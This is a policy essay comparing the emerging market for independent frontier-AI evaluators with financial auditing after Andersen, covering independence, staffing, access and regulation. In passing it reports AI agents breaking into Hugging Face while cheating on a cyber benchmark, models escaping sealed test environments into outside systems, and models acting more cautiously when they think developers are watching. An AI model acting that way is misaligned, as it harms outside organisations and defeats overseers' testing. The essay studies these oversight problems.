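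In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues explained that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The exception for a shortage of assessors works like the phased deadlines for internal control audits, since both delay demand until there are enough people to do the work. But a developer that would prefer not to be tested has little reason to look hard for an assessor.

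The US federal government has relied on promises. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the largest developers agreed to use an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled how to fund these third parties, how much they would see, or whom they would report to.

### What the comparison with financial audits is meant to teach

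Brundage and colleagues make the fullest comparison. His coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain from a bigger market for audits. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

Supporters of the comparison argue that financial auditing shows outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive information and publish conclusions that other people trust. In their view, a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, corresponds to a company's accounts, and the developer's safety and security measures correspond to internal controls. AI auditors could judge both, as financial auditors do under SOX, and would owe their first duty to the public instead of the client.

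The paper also borrows the idea that auditors should state how much confidence an audit gives, and it proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, which is about the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the top two technically out of reach for now. Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, so the fourth level would require more of AI auditors than anyone requires of the Big Four.

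Their warnings come mainly from Enron and from Wirecard in Germany. They suggest that these failures show what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. This describes Arthur Andersen poorly, because only its Houston office and the partners there depended heavily on Enron. The warning fits AI evaluators better, because a small evaluator could earn most of its income from one developer.

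Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those limits, and the small number of frontier companies supports their doubt. They name seven companies with published safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Even a monopoly evaluator that served all seven equally and had no other income would get 14% of its fees from each, which is above the 10% limit. If four evaluators shared the seven clients, each would have one or two, and every client would supply at least half of its evaluator's fees. Work for smaller AI companies would reduce this dependence, but with so few frontier clients, adding evaluators makes each one more dependent on its clients.

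Changing who pays evaluators would remove the conflict between competition and independence. In an appendix on the risks of payment by the audited company, Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, business users of AI in sensitive sectors, and an industry-wide levy as alternatives. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress by the end of 2026. A levy on public companies already funds the PCAOB. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on AI developers with combined annual sales of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, somewhat more than the budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

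By the autumn of 2026, developers had not adopted any of these. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Self-funded nonprofits take no fees from the developer, but the amount of testing they can do depends on donors.

Brundage and colleagues use Andersen as a lesson about conflicts of interest but don't discuss what happened to the audit market after its collapse. They warn that relying on a few evaluators creates a single point of failure, and advise governments to watch capacity and concentration when introducing audit requirements. The history of the audit market since 2002 can help test how serious that danger is.

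### If an evaluator closed

When Andersen collapsed, its American staff could move to four rivals that together had more than twice as many people. METR probably has more staff than Apollo, so a rival of Apollo's size would have to at least double to absorb it. The UK AI Security Institute is bigger than either and could hire some of METR's staff. But government testers choose what to study partly according to national priorities, so they might not continue METR's work.

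The Big Four also wanted Andersen's auditors because they brought paying clients with them. METR's evaluators would bring no fees from developers, so a rival that hired them would need new donations to pay their salaries. AI developers have money and want the same skills, so a failed evaluator's staff could easily end up working for the companies they used to test, whereas most of Andersen's audit staff who stayed in the profession went on auditing.

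An evaluator could fail if its donors withdrew, a developer ended its access, or it lost its reputation. Andersen's history suggests that losing its reputation is the fastest way to fail. METR already faces attacks on its reputation. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too closely tied to the top developers. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR for links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long worried about dangers from AI.

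Losing an evaluator today would disrupt developers' business much less than Andersen's collapse disrupted its clients. A public company must file audited accounts, so Andersen's clients had to find another firm within weeks. A developer that lost METR could still release its next model, but the public and the officials who rely on evaluators' reports would know less about the model's risks.

Once audits become mandatory in Illinois in 2028, a developer whose auditor closed mid-audit would have to find another or break the law. The SEC gave Andersen's clients a 60-day extension, but the Illinois bill's audit provisions include none for developers whose auditor fails. If the few other evaluators were busy, an extension would help an AI developer more than it helped Andersen's clients.

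### Testing incidents that crossed company lines

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide reported that they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and began to look into the Anthropic one.

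Cyber tests are dangerous to run because the tester has a model attack a simulated network, and a mistake in the setup can leave a path to real computers. The developer, the supplier of the test environment and the company that hosts it may each be responsible for part of the same test. Irregular has supplied cyber tests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A fault in such a supplier's environment could therefore affect several developers at once, much as an audit firm that misreads an accounting rule can repeat the error across an industry where it has most of the clients.

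Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations after the breaches. It had no legal duty to keep commissioning them. Andersen's clients still had to have an audit after dropping the firm, so demand moved to other firms along with the staff. When a developer stops outside testing altogether, demand disappears for a while, and suppliers that made no mistake also lose work. A general-purpose evaluator might survive a gap of a few weeks more easily than a specialist in cyber tests.

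The case for a halt is still strong, because breaking into a stranger's computers during a test is itself harmful. A large audit firm can damage its client's reputation or lose confidential files, but an ordinary financial audit does not involve attacking anyone.

### A small workforce and two kinds of demand

SOX gave auditors a little over 27 months between its signing in July 2002 and the first financial years that needed an internal control audit. Illinois has given developers and auditors just under 18 months. The PCAOB's standard for the new audits became final only five months before the first ones, and AI audits do not yet have a comparable standard. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the trade group CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, has argued that no credible independent audit ecosystem exists yet. CCIA has an interest in delay, but its claim is close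 to Brundage and colleagues' view that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not exist in January 2026.

The Illinois duty is far smaller than section 404(b) in the number of audits it requires. Companies filed more than 3,200 internal control reports in the first year of SOX. Only a few developers earn over $500 million a year and train models large enough for the act to cover, so Illinois may need fewer than a dozen audits. AI evaluators could probably staff that many compliance reviews, especially if accountants and lawyers did part of the work.

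Most of the extra hours are likely to come from the change in how evaluators work. Until recently, they often tested a finished model in the last days or weeks before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and a short test cannot show whether the company would notice. Apollo stands to win longer contracts if developers accept this argument, but the Hugging Face break-in supports it because it happened before release.

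Embedding evaluators in a developer takes many more hours of work than a short test. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people and will stay for four months. Those six people are 30% to 40% of Apollo's staff, as estimated in January. Keeping six people all year at each of the seven companies with safety policies would take 42 people, compared with 36 to 70 at METR and Apollo combined. Two or three organisations of that size could not supply permanent teams to the whole industry and continue their other research.

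The headcount understates the shortage of necessary skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. This may be too strict, since a financial auditor can test a sales system without having worked in sales. But most people who understand how developers train the newest models work for those developers.

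Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, and letting people without full accreditation do limited tasks. This could add junior staff fairly quickly. Experienced people would probably still be the bottleneck, because in the first years of section 404, PCAOB inspectors found audit teams relying on standard forms for decisions that needed more senior judgement.

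Evaluators have also tried to replace staff with AI. For its Hugging Face investigation, METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, some of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and about 1.2 million file fragments. Hall and Thompson (2026) reported in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI processing. The team had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its processing limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, so the investigators relied on the company they were investigating for their tools.

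The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged in their report that the AI agents they had used for much of the analysis had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. Software that reads every transcript can cover far more than a person could, but someone still has to check its conclusions, just as a partner has to supervise an offshore audit team.

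### New entrants and the Big Four

Most of the barriers that kept a fifth audit firm out of the top tier do not apply to a new AI evaluator, which can work in one country and matter with a few dozen people. The number of evaluators has grown as a result. Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Developers now also hire Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its own clients.

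Access is the main barrier for a new evaluator. Most evaluators can use only what an ordinary customer can, and the developer decides who sees more. A newcomer needs inside access to build a reputation but can't get that access without one. A similar problem kept mid-tier audit firms from winning large clients.

Lawsuits are another barrier that evaluators share with auditors. A developer could sue over a critical report that lowered its share price, and a nonprofit with a few dozen staff has little money to defend itself. Like a liability cap for auditors, legal protection for evaluators would help small organisations to enter but could also protect careless ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose protecting only evaluators who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

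New entrants may not keep the market from becoming concentrated in the long run. Brundage and colleagues describe how many laboratories entered the market for testing consumer products once demand was large enough. A few big organisations still dominate that market because they can spread the cost of equipment, accreditation and field staff over many kinds of product.

The Big Four have started to sell AI assurance. In June 2025 PwC launched Assurance for AI, and the *Financial Times* reported that Deloitte and EY were preparing similar services. These are mainly for companies that want someone to check the AI systems they use, such as a bank's lending software. No Big Four firm is on the lists of evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI published in October and November 2026. Accenture, a consultancy that grew out of Andersen's consulting business, is on Anthropic's list.

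The Illinois law could bring the Big Four into auditing frontier developers. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. The auditor must show that it has employed or contracted with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could subcontract the technical work to a specialist. Brundage and colleagues recommend such partnerships. The partnerships would add a large firm's staff and procedures but few experts, and several accounting firms might hire the same few specialists.

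### Conflicts of interest among a few candidates

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, asks developers to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant commercial business with them, and whose pay does not depend on the findings. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed it. These conditions are close to the independence rules for auditors, and they similarly reduce the number of eligible candidates.

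Accenture would probably fail the condition on commercial business. Anthropic chose it as the first evaluator to work inside Anthropic, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's criteria also require independence and rule out evaluators that hold its shares, but a consultancy that earns money by installing Claude at other companies has a reason to want Claude to look safe.

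Most of the Big Four would have the same problem. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business products in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to its roughly 470,000 employees. EY audits Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and Deloitte audits Microsoft. An auditor may sell these clients other services that the law permits and the audit committee approves, but a firm that also judged a client's AI safety would have one more reason to keep that client happy. Apollo promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, and would have the same problem if it sold much of it to a developer it was evaluating.

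The nonprofits have fewer commercial ties and more personal ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed out that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that METR has disclosed strong social ties between the two groups. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if the accountants' rules applied to it.

One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. Accounting rules would probably treat the marriage as a conflict for a later audit. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. SOX's cooling-off rule covers moves in the opposite direction, from the auditor to a senior post at the client. Brundage and colleagues want waiting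 periods in both directions.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that former developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are right that there is a trade-off between independence and expertise. Many experts also own shares in the companies they used to work for, and some cannot easily sell them because the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the audited company but let other shareholders help if they disclose their holdings. This compromise would be unacceptable in a Big Four audit, where there are enough qualified people to replace anyone who has a conflict.

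### Who sets the terms

Britain's Competition Commission found that large companies are often in a weak bargaining position with their auditors. AI developers are in a much stronger position with their evaluators. A few wealthy developers choose among small organisations that want access to their models, and can offer each organisation different conditions.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are the clearest example. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, the company can in many cases approve the members of an evaluation team and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also acknowledged that METR's review would be narrower than METR had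 proposed in October.

HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a reprint of an NPR report, adds that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but thought the programme did not keep Altman's promise.

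Financial auditors can resist this kind of pressure because professional standards define what evidence they need. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and investors and regulators notice. AI evaluators have no standard wording for reporting that they received only part of what they requested. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks evaluators to disclose the nature of their access, which would help readers judge a report even if the developer did not grant more.

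Access to people may matter as much as access to documents. When the Australian regulator reviewed complaints from the Big Four's staff, it learned of alleged fabrications that an inspector reading the files might not have recognised. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a dispute like this can discourage employees from talking to evaluators.

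Working closely with a developer's staff can also make evaluators less independent. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle, told Krywko that seating auditors beside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Financial audit rules limit this familiarity by requiring lead partners to hand over after five years, but an organisation with 20 people may have nobody to take over.

Evaluators of AI models face a difficulty that has no close equivalent in accounting. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who they think they are talking to, and are more cautious with AI developers' staff. Managers may also mislead their auditors, but an auditor can ask a bank or a customer to confirm a balance. An evaluator has no outside record of how a model would have behaved unobserved. Sampling ordinary use would help, but Jacob Steinhardt,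 who leads Transluce, objected that it cannot reveal new problems before they happen.

### Penalties and a regulator for evaluators

Prosecutors may have spared KPMG in 2005 partly because only three other large firms would have remained. No authority has yet faced such a choice about an AI evaluator, because no public body inspects evaluators and punishes bad work as the PCAOB does for auditors. California's registry could become a first step toward such oversight. Evaluators are so few that a state that removed one might leave some developers without a qualified auditor, so the moral hazard problem could appear as soon as audits become compulsory.

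Scarcity is more likely to protect developers in the near future. A developer that missed its Illinois audit could claim that it could not find a qualified auditor, and officials who knew how few there were might accept this. The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million, and then up to $3 million, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. Even the smallest company the act covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, would lose at most 0.6% of that for a violation.

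Governments have sometimes been willing to pursue developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the suit shows that a state can act against a developer without relying on an evaluator's opinion.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, accredit evaluators, inspect their work and have the power to revoke their accreditation. It would pay more than a government agency so it could hire people who understand the technology. Individuals would earn certificates at several levels, with extra qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity.

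The PCAOB's history supports parts of this plan. Its inspections produced the only comparable public record of how well audit firms do their work. But failure rates are informative only when many audits are inspected. The PCAOB reviews hundreds of audits a year, and even then the rate for a single firm can vary widely. If Illinois produced seven audits a year, one bad audit would move the failure rate by 14 percentage points. With so few audits, an AI regulator would have to judge each one in detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second evaluator repeat the work with the same access, which would take up experts who are already scarce.

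Registration and inspection would also cost a 20-person nonprofit proportionately more than a Big Four firm or Accenture. Strict accreditation in the first years could therefore push the market towards large consultancies, which have more of the commercial ties that the AI Evaluator Forum objects to. A regulator could reduce this effect by charging fees in proportion to revenue and, at first, accepting experience in place of formal certificates.

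Politics is another risk for an AI equivalent of the PCAOB, as the 2025 attempt to abolish the PCAOB showed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint and remove the AI body's board members, which would make it harder for one country or industry to capture. They also want people from outside the AI and auditing industries to be well represented on the board. Getting several governments to agree would take time, and they accept that pressure from customers, investors and insurers would have to substitute for the board until then.

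They prefer private auditors under public oversight because they think most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. But they estimate that the British government has the largest team in the field. No state-run firm audits public companies in Britain or the United States, so there was no public substitute when Andersen collapsed. The UK AI Security Institute could continue some testing if a private evaluator failed, and it does not need developers' fees. Like the private evaluators, though, it depends on developers for deeper access to unreleased models.
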